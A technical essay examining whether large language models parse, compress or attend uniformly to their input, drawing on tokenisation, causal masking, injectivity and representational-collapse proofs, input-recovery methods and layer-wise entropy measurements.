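# Do language models normalise or compress their input before reasoning over it?

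## The competing accounts and the machinery they describe

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of text fragments and computes, for every fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. When people use such a model as an agent, it also writes calls to outside programs, such as a database query, a shell command or a web search, and the output of those programs becomes part of its input. This output is often long and untidy, and engineers, researchers and popular writers describe what the network does with it in three incompatible ways. In the first account, the network cleans and parses the text, then reasons over the result. In the second, it compresses the text into a gist. In the third, it attends to everything at once. Anyone deciding whether to tidy up tool output before giving it to a model relies, knowingly or not, on one of these accounts.

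A short example is enough to follow the whole route. Suppose a monitoring tool returns three lines and a user's question comes after them:

```
09:14:07  WARN   db-2  retry=3
09:14:09  ERROR  db-2  status=503
{"time":"09:14:12","level":"error","host":"db-7","status":504}

Which hosts returned an error?
```

The first two lines are ordinary log lines in columns. The last record is in JSON, which represents data as named fields. A correct answer names db-2 and db-7, so the model has to treat the two error records as the same kind of fact although they share almost no formatting. Normalisation here means giving different surface forms of the same content the same or nearly the same internal representation.

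### From the tool to the first token of the answer

These lines pass through a harness, the software around the model that runs tools and controls what text enters the context, before they reach the network. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, list what harnesses commonly do with JSON responses: append the response as it is, prune it until it fits, have a language model summarise it, or have a language model write code to process it. They left summarising out of their experiments because it lost information in early trials, particularly the relationships that the JSON structure carried.

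A harness can also withhold text from the model. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents a chemistry simulator's report in several ways. These included pasting it into the context, cut to 100,000 characters, and leaving it in a file with a table of contents so that the agent could open the parts it wanted. In one run of the file version, GPT-5.1 read 2.75065 from a smaller output file of its own and chose the wrong option, 2.750. It never opened the report, which gave the same value as 2.751. The report was therefore never in the network's input, so the error is not evidence that the network skimmed it. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes two more operations of this sort: clearing old tool results from the history, and compaction, in which a model summarises the conversation and the agent continues from the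 summary.

If the harness passes the log on unchanged, the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and gives the model a number for each one. The tokeniser is also a program outside the network. It might split `db-7` into `db`, `-` and `7`. Many tokenisers attach a space to the word after it, so "error" gets one number after a quotation mark in the JSON and a different number after a space in the question. The capitalised ERROR gets a third number, or several if it is split into more than one token.

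Some tokenisers apply limited, fixed normalisation. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, allows é to be written either as one character or as an e followed by an accent. The normal form NFC converts both to the single character, and NFKC also converts full-width digits and typographic ligatures to ordinary characters. Google's T5 tokeniser applies a variant of NFKC and collapses runs of spaces, which would remove the column alignment in the log above. The uncased version of BERT lowercases everything and strips accents. Qwen2 applies NFC. GPT-2 works on raw bytes and changes nothing, so its tokens convert back into exactly the original text. None of these steps maps a log column and a JSON field onto a common form, so if the two error records end up alike, that happens in the layers of the network.

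Each token number then selects a row of a learned table, the embedding matrix. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026) gives the table's size as about 128,000 rows of 8,192 numbers each in Llama 3 70B, and about 262,000 rows of 5,376 in Gemma 3 27B. A token selects the same row wherever it occurs, so at this point the `db` of db-2 and the `db` of db-7 have the same vector, apart from any position information the model adds.

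The vectors next pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced this architecture, the transformer. In the original design and in current models, the feed-forward part processes each position separately and identically, so only attention can connect `504` with `db-7`. Both parts add their output to a running vector called the residual stream, and its value at one position after a given layer is the hidden state. Each layer also includes layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a vector and, despite its name, is unrelated to making two log formats alike.

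Attention runs as several heads in parallel, each with its own learned weights. From the hidden states, one row per position, a head computes a matrix of queries $Q$, one of keys $K$ and one of values $V$, and outputs

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V .$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ scores every query against every key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector, stops the scores from growing with that length, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. $M$ is the causal mask, with $M_{ij}=0$ for $j\le i$ and $M_{ij}=-\infty$ for $j>i$. A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of exactly zero, so the output at position $i$ is

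$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j ,$$

a weighted average of the values $v_j$ at that position and the ones before it, with weights $a_{ij}$. A head at `504` could, for instance, put most of its weight on the tokens of `db-7` and so copy the host's name into the position that holds the status code.

The model processes the whole input this way in one pass, called prefill, and the software stores the keys and values of every position at every layer in the KV cache. The hidden state at the last position yields the probabilities for the next token. Suppose that token is `db`. In decoding, `db` enters the network as one more position, its queries read the cached keys and values of everything before it, and the model produces the next token. This repeats, one pass per token, until the answer is complete. *Read Once, Answer Many* (2026) explains that prefill multiplies large matrices together, whereas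 attention during decoding spends most of its time fetching stored keys and values from memory.

### Parse, then reason

*Layers of Meaning*, a Substack essay, gives a popular version of the parse-first account. It argues that tokenisation produces "noisy, inconsistent input", so early layers have to rebuild a unit such as "Eiffel Tower" from its pieces before the model can reason about it. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted layers from working models and swapped neighbouring ones, and the pattern of damage suggested that inference runs in stages. Bau Lab's *Transformer Stages* summarises their scheme as four stages, beginning with detokenisation, which assembles word-level representations from fragments. In mathematical and symbolic tasks, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that outer layers mainly preserve and route input features, while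 middle layers reorganise them into more transferable, rule-level representations. The version closest to normalisation comes from an MIT news article, *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data*, whose headline says they do so "in a general way".

"Parsing" refers to four different tasks in this literature. The first is splitting text into tokens, which the tokeniser does before the network runs. The second is assembling words, such as joining `db`, `-` and `7` into a single name. The third is recovering sentence structure, such as working out that "hosts" is the subject of "returned" in the question. The fourth is recovering record structure, such as tying 504 to db-7 and not to db-2, as a JSON parser would. A network might assemble words reliably in its early layers and never build anything like a table of records, so success at one task is weak evidence of success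 at another. The example depends mostly on record structure, which the detokenisation findings do not cover.

To be testable, the account needs a parsing stage, a range of layers that works out the structure of the input before later layers use it. In the example, it predicts that after some layer the network represents the two error records in nearly the same way, apart from the host, the code and the time, even though one came as columns and the other as JSON. Swapping the representations of the two hosts at that layer should then swap the hosts in the model's later answers. It would count against the account if traces of the original format persisted up to the layers that produce the answer and the answer's accuracy depended on the format. The account would fail if the network linked hosts to error codes only at the positions of the question, when the link was needed, because the supposed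 parsing would then be part of the reasoning.

The layer-deletion results partly support the idea that early layers parse the input for later layers to use. Without any retraining, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the top next token, and interfering with the early and final layers did the most damage. This pattern fits well with the early layers doing something indispensable, but it doesn't show that they are parsing. The models' tolerance for losing middle layers is also hard to reconcile with a process in which every layer needs the finished output of the one before.

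### Compress to a gist

*IntroLM* (2026), a paper on having models assess a prompt during prefill, asserts the gist account almost in passing. It argues that the final token's hidden state encodes the full input sequence and that decoding starts from that representation. The second claim is misleading about the mechanism, because every new token can read the cached keys and values of every earlier position. *IntroLM* itself reports that a classifier does poorly at judging a prompt's complexity from this final state, and attributes this to training having shaped the state for producing text. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that an average over the hidden states of generated tokens captures the input's meaning better than any one token's state does. That result concerns tokens the model wrote, and it measures general meaning rather than what the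 model needs for an answer, but it gives little support to the idea that everything collects in a single place.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "compression", which has three separate meanings here.

- Losing information about the input: two different logs lead to the same internal state, and nothing downstream can tell them apart.
- Using fewer directions in vector space: the hidden states lie close to a small subspace of the thousands of dimensions available to them.
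- Keeping fewer positions: the model stores fewer vectors than there were tokens.

The number of dimensions that hidden states use doesn't determine whether they distinguish every input. Points on a single line may all be distinct, so hidden states could occupy very few directions and still identify every input exactly. A network could also use all its dimensions and still give two inputs the same hidden state. The standard transformer keeps every position, with a key and a value for each token in every head. Only special designs keep fewer, such as the learned "gist tokens" that *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) surveys. Each act of attention loses some information, since a head returns an average and different sets of values can have the same average. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged this as a reduced effective resolution and offered multiple heads as the remedy. But the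 values stay in the cache, and another head or a later token can return to them with a different query.

Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* uses "compression" in another sense, to mean that training reduces an enormous body of text to a set of weights. Whether or not that is right, it doesn't directly bear on what happens to a particular log when a model processes it.

Testing the gist account requires specifying where the gist is stored. If it forms at the last few positions of the log, an experimenter could let the model process the log normally, block all later attention to the other log positions, and then ask the question. The answer should still be correct if the gist carries the content. If it isn't, the model was still using the original positions. A behavioural test looks for the kind of error a gist would cause. In *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*,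 Deng, Zhang and colleagues studied models that do compress context into gist tokens. They found only slight losses on document question answering and retrieval-augmented generation (answering from retrieved texts), but serious difficulty with synthetic recall, where the model has to reproduce specific items. An ordinary model that worked from a gist should show the same pattern. It would correctly report that the log was about failing database hosts but get the timestamp 09:14:12 wrong. Exact copying of arbitrary strings from anywhere in a long log is therefore evidence against the account.

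### Attend to everything at once

This description has the most official backing of the three. Anthropic writes that the transformer "enables every token to attend to every other token", which gives $n^2$ pairwise relationships for $n$ tokens. A DeepLearning.AI course text, *why long context fails*, makes the same claim. Popular writing describes this as a kind of perception. According to *LLM, context window, and why the hell it keeps forgetting*, a model whose context is full of old command outputs "sees it all at once" and cannot separate the useful parts from the trash.

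This is partly right, because within one layer during prefill, no position has to wait for another. The model computes the queries, keys and values for all positions together, and the attention outputs for the first token of the log and the last token of the question come out of the same matrix product. Vaswani and colleagues emphasised that self-attention connects any two positions in a constant number of steps, however far apart they are, whereas the older recurrent networks had to carry information along the sequence one position at a time.

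However, "every other token" is accurate for an encoder, the half of the original transformer that read the source sentence in translation. The models behind today's chatbots and agents are mostly decoders with a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *PackServe* (2026), a paper on scheduling requests to models, gives $N(N+1)/2$ query–key pairs per head for $N$ new tokens, plus $NC$ more if $C$ earlier tokens are already in the cache. If the log and its question come to 60 tokens, that makes 1,830 pairs, compared with 3,600 in an encoder. The number of pairs still grows with the square of the length, so Anthropic's point about long contexts holds.

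Layers also run in order. In the first layer, a head at `504` can read the token `7` only as a digit with a position. A head can read it as part of a host name only after an earlier layer has added that information, so a fact that takes several steps to assemble takes several layers. Decoding is sequential too, because the model needs the first token of its answer before it can compute the second. Prefill can run in parallel but doesn't have to. Many systems use chunked prefill, described in *QUOKA* (2026), which splits the prompt into blocks and processes them in order, with each block reading the keys and values of the blocks before it. This works because the causal mask prevents any block from depending on a later one.

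Trained models also spread attention very unevenly over the tokens it can reach. The weights in a row add up to one, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. In Dream-7B, *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) found that the weight response tokens placed on the prompt fell off quickly with distance, apart from a few spikes, the largest of which took 25% of the total. Dream-7B is a diffusion model, which refines many tokens together and has no causal mask, so this figure does not transfer to ordinary decoders. Ordinary decoders have their own uneven patterns, such as attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first in the sequence, that receive a lot of weight but carry little content.

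For decoders, the mask already contradicts the literal claim, so no experiment is needed. It is still worth testing the weaker claim that the answer position draws directly on the log's original positions, wherever they are, without an intermediate digest. The blocking experiment described for the gist account can distinguish that account from the weaker claim, because the answer should fail if the weaker claim is true. Shuffling the records should also make little difference in that case.

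### A document placed before its question

The causal mask has one consequence that constrains all three accounts, and it follows in a few lines. Let the log occupy positions $1$ to $m$ and the question positions $m+1$ to $n$. Write $x_i$ for the token at position $i$ and $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for its hidden state after layer $\ell$. Before the first layer, $h_i^{(0)}$ depends only on $x_i$ and on the position. Each layer then computes

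$$h_i^{(\ell+1)}=F_\ell\!\left(h_1^{(\ell)},\dots,h_i^{(\ell)}\right),$$

because attention at position $i$ reaches no further than $i$ and the feed-forward part reaches nothing but $i$. By induction, $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is a function of $x_1,\dots,x_i$ at every layer. For any position in the log, with $i\le m$, the question does not occur in that list. The hidden states of the log are therefore the same whether the next line is "Which hosts returned an error?" or "How many seconds passed between the first line and the last?"

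Commercial systems depend on the keys and values of past tokens never changing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this is why a server can store them in a KV cache and reuse them. A provider that processes a long document once and answers many questions from the cache would get wrong results if a later question could alter the document's representation.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, studied the reverse order, multiple-choice prompts in which the answer options come before the passage they refer to. They prove that the hidden states of the options carry zero mutual information about the passage, given the question and the options themselves, and write that later tokens "cannot retroactively update earlier states (they can only read them)". *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (2024) correctly states that a model cannot take the final question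 into account while it processes the opening sentences. But it goes too far in adding that the model cannot revisit earlier text and has to rely on memorising it. Each position in the question has its own queries over the cache, and those queries can pick out the two error records and pass over the warning.

Because the question comes after the log, any cleaning or parsing at the log's positions has to be general-purpose. The model can select what is relevant only later, at the positions of the question or the answer. If it first writes out a tidy list of errors as part of its reasoning, the model can use both the log and the question to generate each new token. This is parsing in the ordinary sense, but it happens over many passes and in written text that anyone can inspect.

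The order of the context usually helps a model working as an agent. In a typical agent run, the user's request is at the top of the context and the tool call the model wrote in response comes just before the tool output, so the hidden states of the output can depend on both. The log is encoded without the question only when the question comes after it, as in the example.

Some researchers remove the restriction. The segment-based scheme lets tokens within a block of the prompt read in both directions and restores the causal mask for the model's reply. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) replaced the causal mask with a prefix mask, which lets tokens read in both directions across the whole prompt, and fine-tuned the model to use it. The model then gave better answers to questions that combine several documents, and its answers depended less on the order of those documents. The induction above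 does not apply to such models.

### Probes, patching and ablation

Most of the evidence about the inside of the network comes from three techniques, and each supports a different kind of conclusion.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's hidden states. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, used probes to test the common description that early layers handle syntax, middle layers semantics and late layers integration. He fed short texts such as "A church and organ" to a model and fitted support vector machines and ridge regressions to each layer's activations separately. A successful probe shows that the property is present in a form the classifier can use, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe that detects "this record is an error" at the token `503` may be picking up a trace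 of the word ERROR from earlier in the same line that no later layer uses. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form too complex for a simple classifier to read.

Activation patching tests what a representation causes. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs and replaces an internal vector in one run with the corresponding vector from the other. In their multiple-choice prompts, Ok and Lee took the hidden states of the options from a run in which the passage came first and inserted them, in the middle-to-late layers, into a run in which it came last. Average accuracy over 21 models rose from 54.5% to 60.5%, so the content of the options' hidden states affects the answer. But the patch closed only about two fifths of the 14.7-point gap between the two orders, and the result does not show what causes the rest. A patch also copies everything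 in a vector, including information the experimenter had no hypothesis about, and it can put the network into a state that no real input would produce.

Ablation removes or zeroes a component to see what fails without it; the layer deletions of Lad and colleagues are a large-scale case. Ok and Lee ablated a single pathway. With the passage first, they blocked only the attention from the options to the passage, and accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%, so the pathway clearly matters. The block was meant to imitate the constraint that the unfavourable order imposes naturally, but models given that order score 54.5%, twelve points higher, even though the question cannot attend to the passage in that order and could in the ablated runs. Some of the loss probably comes from the intervention itself, which imposes an attention pattern that did not occur in training. Ablation can also understate a component's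 importance. If a second component can do the same job, removing the first changes little, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that it did nothing.

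## Mathematical results on whether input information survives

According to the gist account, some details of a log no longer exist inside the model by the time it answers. Two lines of mathematical theory bear on whether this can happen. One proves that a transformer almost never gives two different prompts the same final state, and the other that the final states of certain long prompts come arbitrarily close together. These results are compatible because states can be extremely close without being equal, though a computer that rounds its numbers may then store them as equal.

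### Why different prompts get different states

A function is injective if it never gives two different inputs the same output. Parts of a transformer, such as the averaging in attention, are not injective. But Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one over the random choice of starting weights, a decoder-only transformer is injective as a function from prompts to the last token's final hidden state.

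Take two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, write $r(s;\theta)$ for the last token's final state when the weights are $\theta$, and let

$$h(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

The prompts collide exactly at the weights where $h(\theta)=0$. The proof shows in four steps that a trained model almost surely doesn't have such weights.

1. Every operation in the network, including the exponentials in the softmax and smooth activation functions such as GELU, is real-analytic in the weights, which means that a power series reproduces it exactly around any point. Combining such operations gives another real-analytic function, so $h$ is real-analytic too. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a line of no width on a dartboard, which a random dart misses with probability one.
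2. $h$ is not zero everywhere, because some weights separate the two prompts. If the last tokens differ, choose weights that make the layers add nothing, which leaves only the token's embedding and position. If the first difference comes earlier, choose one attention head that makes the last position attend almost entirely to that place and copy what is there.
3. Standard initialisation draws the weights from a continuous distribution, so it misses the collision set. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, and finitely many sets of measure zero still have measure zero together.
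4. Gradient descent replaces $\theta$ with $\theta-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $\eta$ the step size. To create a collision with positive probability, a step would have to flatten a region with volume onto a set without any. That can happen only where the determinant of the step's derivative is zero. This determinant is itself real-analytic and not zero everywhere, so those places also have measure zero.

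The proof treats weights as real numbers, which computers only approximate. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer and points out that the fourth step can fail when training clips large gradients, forces weights into a fixed range or updates them in low precision, all of which are common. An engineer could also create a collision on purpose by giving two vocabulary entries the same embedding. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect no collisions in a deployed model, but it doesn't guarantee that there are none.

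Both groups looked for collisions in real models. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-token states of all pairs, about five billion, in six models. They counted any distance below $10^{-6}$ as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. Von Strauss found that the vectors get longer with depth while their separation relative to length stays roughly stable, which probably explains much of that growth.

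In a harder test, Nikolaou and colleagues appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states and compared the results, more than 343 billion pairs per model by their count. Again, they found no collisions. But these pairs differ in their last token, whose embedding feeds directly into the state they measured, and random pairs of prompts differ almost everywhere. Neither test covers two long logs that differ in a single digit somewhere in the middle, which is the case that matters most for tool output.

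Rounding hidden states coarsely can produce collisions. In Llama-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found none among 100,000 film reviews and web texts at 16-bit precision or after rounding the hidden states to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a modest number, mostly in the deepest layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights instead of the states. Rounding weights gives a slightly different network whose states can still take finely graded values.

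### Recovering the text from the states

If the states identify the prompt, it should be possible to recover the text from them. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, does this from left to right. Because of the causal mask, the state at position $t$ doesn't depend on later tokens. Once the algorithm knows the first $t-1$ tokens, it can therefore run the model on candidates for the next one and keep the candidate whose state matches the observed one. At worst it tries the whole vocabulary at every position, but it uses gradients to pick likely candidates first. On GPT-2 Small it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour.

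SIPIT needs the model's weights and the hidden state at every position. Each state only has to identify one token, given the tokens before it, and the residual stream at that position starts from that token's embedding. Recovering the whole input from the last state alone would be far harder. The theorem implies this is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. Their successful recoveries therefore show that the full set of states preserves the text, but not that any one state does so in a recoverable form. A defender of the gist account could accept this result.

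*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) applies a different search to the same problem. It adjusts a continuous vector until the model's state matches the observed one, then picks a token. With GPT-2 Small and ten-token excerpts from web pages, exact recovery rose from 66.9% to 97.5% when the search used twice as many optimisation steps and five times as many candidates. Most errors involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours.

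These errors were search failures rather than collisions, because the wrong tokens did not reproduce the observed state. By the end of the prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger than in a correct recovery. In a comparison on 100 of these excerpts, SIPIT recovered every prompt and took 0.65 seconds per token, while the continuous method took at least 17.8 seconds. All these prompts are short for tool output, and the longest that Nikolaou and colleagues timed had 200 tokens.

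### When long inputs become almost identical

A year before the injectivity proof, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, had proved a result that seems to point the other way. It concerns a sequence of $n$ tokens and a second sequence that is the same except that its last token occurs once more, such as a row of ones and a row with one more one. Assume that the vectors for the tokens are bounded and that the influence of positional information fades to zero with distance. Then for any $\varepsilon>0$, however small, the final states of the two last tokens satisfy

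$$\lVert v_n^{(L)}-v_{n+1}^{*(L)}\rVert_1<\varepsilon$$

once $n$ is large enough, where $L$ is the number of layers and the star marks the longer sequence. Barbero and colleagues call this representational collapse.

The proof uses the fact that when attention scores are bounded, the share of attention any one token can get shrinks as the sequence grows. The extra token therefore contributes less and less, and the weights on the other tokens become nearly the same in both sequences, as do the weighted averages. The residual connection then adds the vector already at the last position, which is identical in both sequences because they end in the same token. The two states therefore enter the next layer almost equal, and the same argument applies again.

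This proof depends on the repeated last token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) describes the collapse as happening to two sequences that differ only in their last token. The theorem does not cover that case, because the residual connection carries the two different tokens forward and can keep the states different. The assumption about positions also matters. Barbero and colleagues show that two alternating patterns of attention scores, 1010… and 0101…, give attention distributions that stay clearly different at any length.

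None of this contradicts injectivity, because the two states are still almost surely different at any given length. But the difference can become too small for the computer's number format to represent. In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues measured a difference near the limit of machine precision for sequences of only about 50 ones. With random digits the states converged more slowly but still steadily, and inserting a comma after every third digit kept them apart. Nikolaou and colleagues saw no convergence on ordinary text with GPT-2 Small, and the smallest distances between states grew at first with prompt length and then levelled off.

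Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long row of ones ending in a zero. Once the row reached about 300 digits, the model began to answer "one". The theorem doesn't directly explain this error, because it concerns sequences with the same last token, and the researchers didn't measure Gemini's internal states. Gemini 1.5 dates from 2024, so its error rate is no guide to those of current models. In tool output, the theorem applies most directly to runs of one repeated token, such as padding or a long line of zeros, where a model may be unable to tell 400 repetitions from 401. The tokeniser may reduce this problem, because it often merges repeated characters into a few longer tokens.

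### Routes through the causal mask

Over-squashing, a term from graph neural networks, is the broader problem of too much information passing through too few fixed-size vectors. Barbero and colleagues measure it by how much the final state $y_n$ responds to a small change in the input vector at position $i$, and derive a bound of the form

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert\le C\sum_{\text{routes } i\to n}\ \prod_{\text{steps}}\bar\alpha ,$$

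where $\bar\alpha$ is the attention weight of a step, with an extra term for staying at the same position through the residual connection. At each layer, information can stay where it is or move to a later position. In a 32-layer model, information from the last token has one route to the final state, because it can only stay. From the token before it there are 32 routes, since the single move can happen at any layer, and from the one before that there are 528.

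Early tokens therefore have more chances to influence the result, which fits Gemini's better performance when asked for the first digit of a row. With infinitely many layers and the same attention pattern in each, only the first token would affect the result, though Barbero and colleagues note that many mechanisms prevent this in practice. Lee describes a related danger, that repeated averaging makes all tokens alike, and mentions attention sinks as a possible safeguard.

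The bound is limited as evidence about how models process their input. It is an upper limit, so it can prove that a token's influence is small but not that it is large. Its derivation also treats the attention weights as fixed and independent of the input, but a trained head finds the right record by changing those weights according to the input.

### One changed digit in an average

Rounding can erase a small difference between inputs. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over $n$ tokens, and every token has the value 1 in some coordinate. If changing one digit in the log raises one of those values to 2, the average moves from 1 to $1+1/n$. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in language models, keeps eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are $1/128\approx 0.008$ apart.

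With 100 tokens, the new average is 1.01, which rounds to 1.0078, so the change survives. With 300 tokens, it is 1.0033, which rounds to 1, so the change is lost. An average that starts at exactly 1 loses the change from 256 tokens on, when the shift is no more than half a step. An average that starts between two representable numbers can lose it soon after 128 tokens, when the shift becomes smaller than a full step.

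Real heads can do much better, mainly because they don't spread their attention evenly. If a head gives the changed token a weight of one half, the average moves by one half regardless of the log's length. Under softmax, a token needs a score of $\ln(n-1)$ to reach that weight against $n-1$ others with a score of zero. This score grows very slowly with length and is only about 9.2 for 10,000 tokens. However, a head can't pick out one token by its content in a row of identical tokens, which is why Barbero and colleagues' example is so hard and why a varied log may be easier.

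The toy example also exaggerates the rounding. Floating-point numbers are spaced more finely near zero, so if the other tokens contributed 0 instead of 1, bfloat16 would store a shift of $1/300$ with an error below half a percent. The shift could still vanish when the network adds it to a larger number in the residual stream. But a state has thousands of coordinates, and the change survives if it alters any of them. Attention software also often adds up the terms in 32-bit numbers and rounds only the result. If the running total were kept in bfloat16 instead, a sum of ones would stop at 256, because the format can't represent 257 and rounds it down.

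von Strauss gives a general condition under which rounding is harmless. Rounding to steps of size $\delta$ moves each of $d$ coordinates by at most $\delta/2$, and so moves the whole vector by at most $\delta\sqrt{d}/2$. Two states at a distance $m$ therefore cannot merge if

$$\delta<\frac{m}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

Hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 coordinates, so $\sqrt{d}=64$. The smallest distance that Nikolaou and colleagues found between two prompts' final-layer states was 0.620, so rounding each coordinate with a step below about $0.620/64 \approx 0.0097$ keeps those states distinct. This threshold holds only for the prompts they tested, and the states for two long logs that differ in one digit could be much closer together.

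Von Strauss also reports that the distance between states, divided by the number of differing tokens, shrinks as prompts get longer. But the test compared random pairs of texts, which differ at nearly every position, so the number of differing tokens grows with length. The ratio would fall even if the distance stayed the same, so this result doesn't show that individual details fade.

### How much text one vector can carry

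Under the gist account, a gist stored in one place has to fit into one vector, which raises the question of how much text one vector can hold. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They placed one trainable vector in front of a frozen model and adjusted it by gradient descent, separately for each text, until the model could reproduce the text from it. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens with over 99% accuracy. The limit for random words was 792 tokens.

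The gap arises because the model can guess part of an ordinary text from its knowledge of language, so the vector has to encode less of it. The limit varied less across texts when measured in bits. On passages from books, the vector removed about 4,900 bits of uncertainty on average, roughly 7% of the 65,536 bits that its 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold.

During the accuracy test, the model received the correct preceding tokens at every step. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that this hid a serious weakness. The remaining errors were concentrated in the first two tokens, and a model that continues from its own wrong first word produces different text. In one set of runs with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 0.4% when the model had to write the text unaided. The paper therefore lengthened the text one token at a time, moving on only when the reconstruction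 was perfect. This still gave an average of 1,438 tokens from a single vector, reproduced exactly in free generation.

However, this result is limited evidence about how a model processes input. Gradient descent produced these vectors for one text at a time, using the target text and many optimisation steps. In ordinary use, a model turns tokens into states in a single forward pass, and these experiments don't show that it would ever produce such a vector.

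The vectors also don't behave like summaries. Tarasov and colleagues placed each vector in front of the text it encoded. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, where guessing would score 25%. On a test where the models had to write out their answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector did hardly any harm. When the experimenters blocked attention to the encoded vector in the first several layers, accuracy on HellaSwag recovered, but the model could no longer reconstruct the text. The vector apparently steers the model into reciting the text, which disrupts its normal processing. A useful summary would help the model answer questions, even if the model couldn't recite the text from it.

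### From distinguishable to used

Two inputs are distinguishable if they lead to different states. The difference is usable if later layers can extract what they need from it, and the model uses it if changing the part of the state that carries it changes the answer. The injectivity theorem establishes only that inputs are distinguishable, which is a weak property. The third step of the proof shows that an untrained network with random weights already has it, even though such a network cannot answer questions about a log. Similarly, a cryptographic hash turns a file into a short code that in practice identifies the file, but nobody can read a timestamp in the file from that code.

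Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a probe never fails because the information is missing. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but the information may be in a form that no later layer can read either. *IntroLM*'s classifier did poorly on the final state, even though that state almost surely identifies the prompt and therefore determines its complexity.

The collapse theorem provides little support for the gist account on ordinary logs. It predicts that a model will lose the length of a repeated run, whereas a model that kept only the gist would lose details like the exact timestamp of one record among many different ones.

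The injectivity theorem rules out only the strictest form of normalisation, in which the column and JSON formats of the same error produce exactly the same state. It sets no minimum distance between states, so an injective network could still normalise its input. For example, it could place the two formats 0.01 apart and two different hosts, db-2 and db-7, 10 apart. Its later layers would then process the two formats in practically the same way while still distinguishing the hosts.

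## Measurements of compression in the middle layers

Even if every prompt has its own hidden states, as expected from the injectivity theorem, the states within a prompt may still crowd into a few directions of vector space. Several groups have measured this crowding layer by layer and found that, in the middle layers of many models, the states appear to collapse onto a single direction. Most of this collapse comes from one token, usually a marker that carries nothing from the input, so it is weaker evidence for the gist account than it first appears.

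### Matrix-based entropy and the valley

At a given layer, the hidden states of a prompt's tokens form a matrix $X$ with one row per token. The sum of the squared lengths of the rows is the matrix's energy. The singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ divide this energy among perpendicular directions, with $\sigma_1^2$ along the direction that holds the most. The matrix-based entropy is

$$H(X)=-\sum_{j=1}^{r}p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2},$$

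where $r$ is the number of directions with any energy at all. It is zero when one direction holds everything and $\log r$ when all $r$ directions hold equal shares. With natural logarithms, $e^{H}$ therefore works as an effective number of directions. Dividing $H$ by $\log r$ gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1.

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) computed this entropy on Wikipedia text for every layer of three kinds of model. In Pythia, a decoder with a causal mask, entropy fell steeply in the middle layers and then recovered. This pattern is now known as the compression valley. BERT, an encoder, kept a high entropy throughout. The curve was flatter in Mamba, which uses a recurrent state instead of attention to carry information along the sequence. The valley was deeper in larger Pythia models and deepened during training. Of five image models, only the one trained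 to predict the next patch of a picture had a valley. Skean and colleagues therefore attributed the valley to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict each element from the ones before it.

They interpret the valley as an information bottleneck, a representation that discards information about the input but keeps what the task needs. They think the middle layers "filter or prune non-local details". As support, they report that some intermediate layer nearly always beat the last one, by 2 to 16% on average, on 32 text-embedding tests, which use a model's hidden states to classify, cluster or rank texts. The entropy also fell in Pythia's middle layers when they filled prompts with repeated tokens, so the measure responds to redundancy in the input.

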